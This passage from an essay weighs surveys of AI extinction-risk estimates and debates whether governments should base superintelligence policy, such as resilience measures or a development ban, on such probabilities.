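Most of these faults limit how precisely we can read the numbers. Self-selection probably raises the experts' estimates, while the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change may lower theirs. We can't tell from the surveys whether the risk is 0.4% or 20%, but near-certainty is rare even among people selected for being worried. At the start of the 2023 collaboration, the highest estimate among the 11 concerned participants was 65%.

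Few forecasters and experts share Yudkowsky and Soares's view, which is some evidence against it, since people who have studied an argument and remain unconvinced may have spotted a weakness in it. It isn't strong evidence, because the same groups were wrong about how fast AI would improve. The surveyors also asked mostly about dates and unconditional risks, so some respondents may have given low figures because they expected superintelligence to arrive late or expected governments to prevent it.

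### Should governments use them?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) makes the best-known argument against basing policy on these estimates. They consider three ways to estimate a risk. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and there is no agreed reference class. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes using the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check. They also think governments owe citizens reasons that people with different beliefs could accept, and they don't think a forecaster's intuition qualifies.

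Policy shouldn't depend on whether a survey asks for percentages or odds, but it could if it were based on calculations using these numbers. With about eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to roughly 30 million expected deaths, which would justify a huge effort. If asking for odds had lowered their answers as much as it lowered the public's, the same calculation would give about 30 deaths.

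However, a government implicitly judges whether the risk is acceptable when it decides whether to let companies build superintelligence, even if it never writes that judgement down. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument counts equally against claims that the risk is too small to bother with.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a 50% risk would justify an aggressive international response. They add, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people still need to understand the problem, or the response will probably fail to address it.

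They are right about anyone who really believes the chance is about 50%. Few people would board an aircraft with those odds, and governments act on much smaller dangers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". But "I don't know" is not the same as 50%. Someone could reach 50% by dividing the future into "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" and treating the two as equally likely, but the same method gives a third if the options are extinction, a bad future with survivors and a good future. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly object that a 50% estimate reached this way has no basis either.

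The reply works better if it drops the fifty-fifty figure and focuses on how low the risk would have to be before strong action became unreasonable. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy, since both were "too damn high". Many AI researchers seem to hold a similar view. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which people can support even if they disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe.

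Kapoor and Narayanan look for policies that make sense whatever the probability is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and invest in society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

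Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics would be worth having whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 30%. They would also help against weaker AIs, human criminals and ordinary bad luck. But they would do little against an AI that surpassed all of humanity at strategy and science, the only kind Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by such an AI at 2% can reasonably support resilience and think a worldwide ban would do too much harm, because it would delay new medicines and might need force to uphold. Resilience alone is very hard to defend if the chance is 50%. Governments therefore need at least a rough probability to choose between resilience alone and a ban, though they can take many other useful steps without one.
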